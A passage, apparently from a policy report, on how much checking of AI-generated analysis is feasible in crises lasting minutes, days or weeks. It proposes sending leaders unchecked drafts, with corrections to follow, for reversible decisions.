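| No generated text in certain documents | Whatever time the model would have saved | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In a crisis lasting minutes, such as a missile warning, almost all the work of safeguarding has to be done in advance. A second model could answer in time, but if it contradicted the first, nobody would have time to work out which was right. The realistic choices are to use a system that has passed tests for that exact task or to keep generated text out of the decision. Logging would still continue, but it would help only investigators after the crisis.

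A crisis lasting days leaves time for most of the safeguards on the list, but not for every paper a human-only group might write. The first week of the Iran war gives a fair idea of the pace. Seven of the 11 turning points that Li and colleagues picked fell in the first four days, and three more came on 3 March alone. A human-only group that started at breakfast could have finished its paper by early afternoon, but part of it might already have been out of date. The group would do better to work on a question that will stay relevant, such as whether the opponent wants a wider war, than on the latest strike.

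When a standoff lasts for weeks, lack of time is no longer a good reason to skip any of these checks. Staff could read several thousand reports, resolve differences between the models' answers, and reword a question and run it again if the answer is doubtful. The limit would then be the number of staff, since five analysts who spend every day checking a model can't do other work.

Most of the delay disappears if the leader receives the draft before the checks are finished. A headquarters could send it at once, marked as unchecked, and send corrections as analysts trace its main claims and a separate group reads the original reports. The leader could use the draft for steps a government can reverse, such as calling an ally or putting a ship on alert, and wait for the checks before ordering an attack. The checks would then delay only the decisions where a mistake would be hardest to undo. This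 approach would fail if the opponent's next move left no time to wait, or if the leader made a decision from the first draft and never read the corrections.
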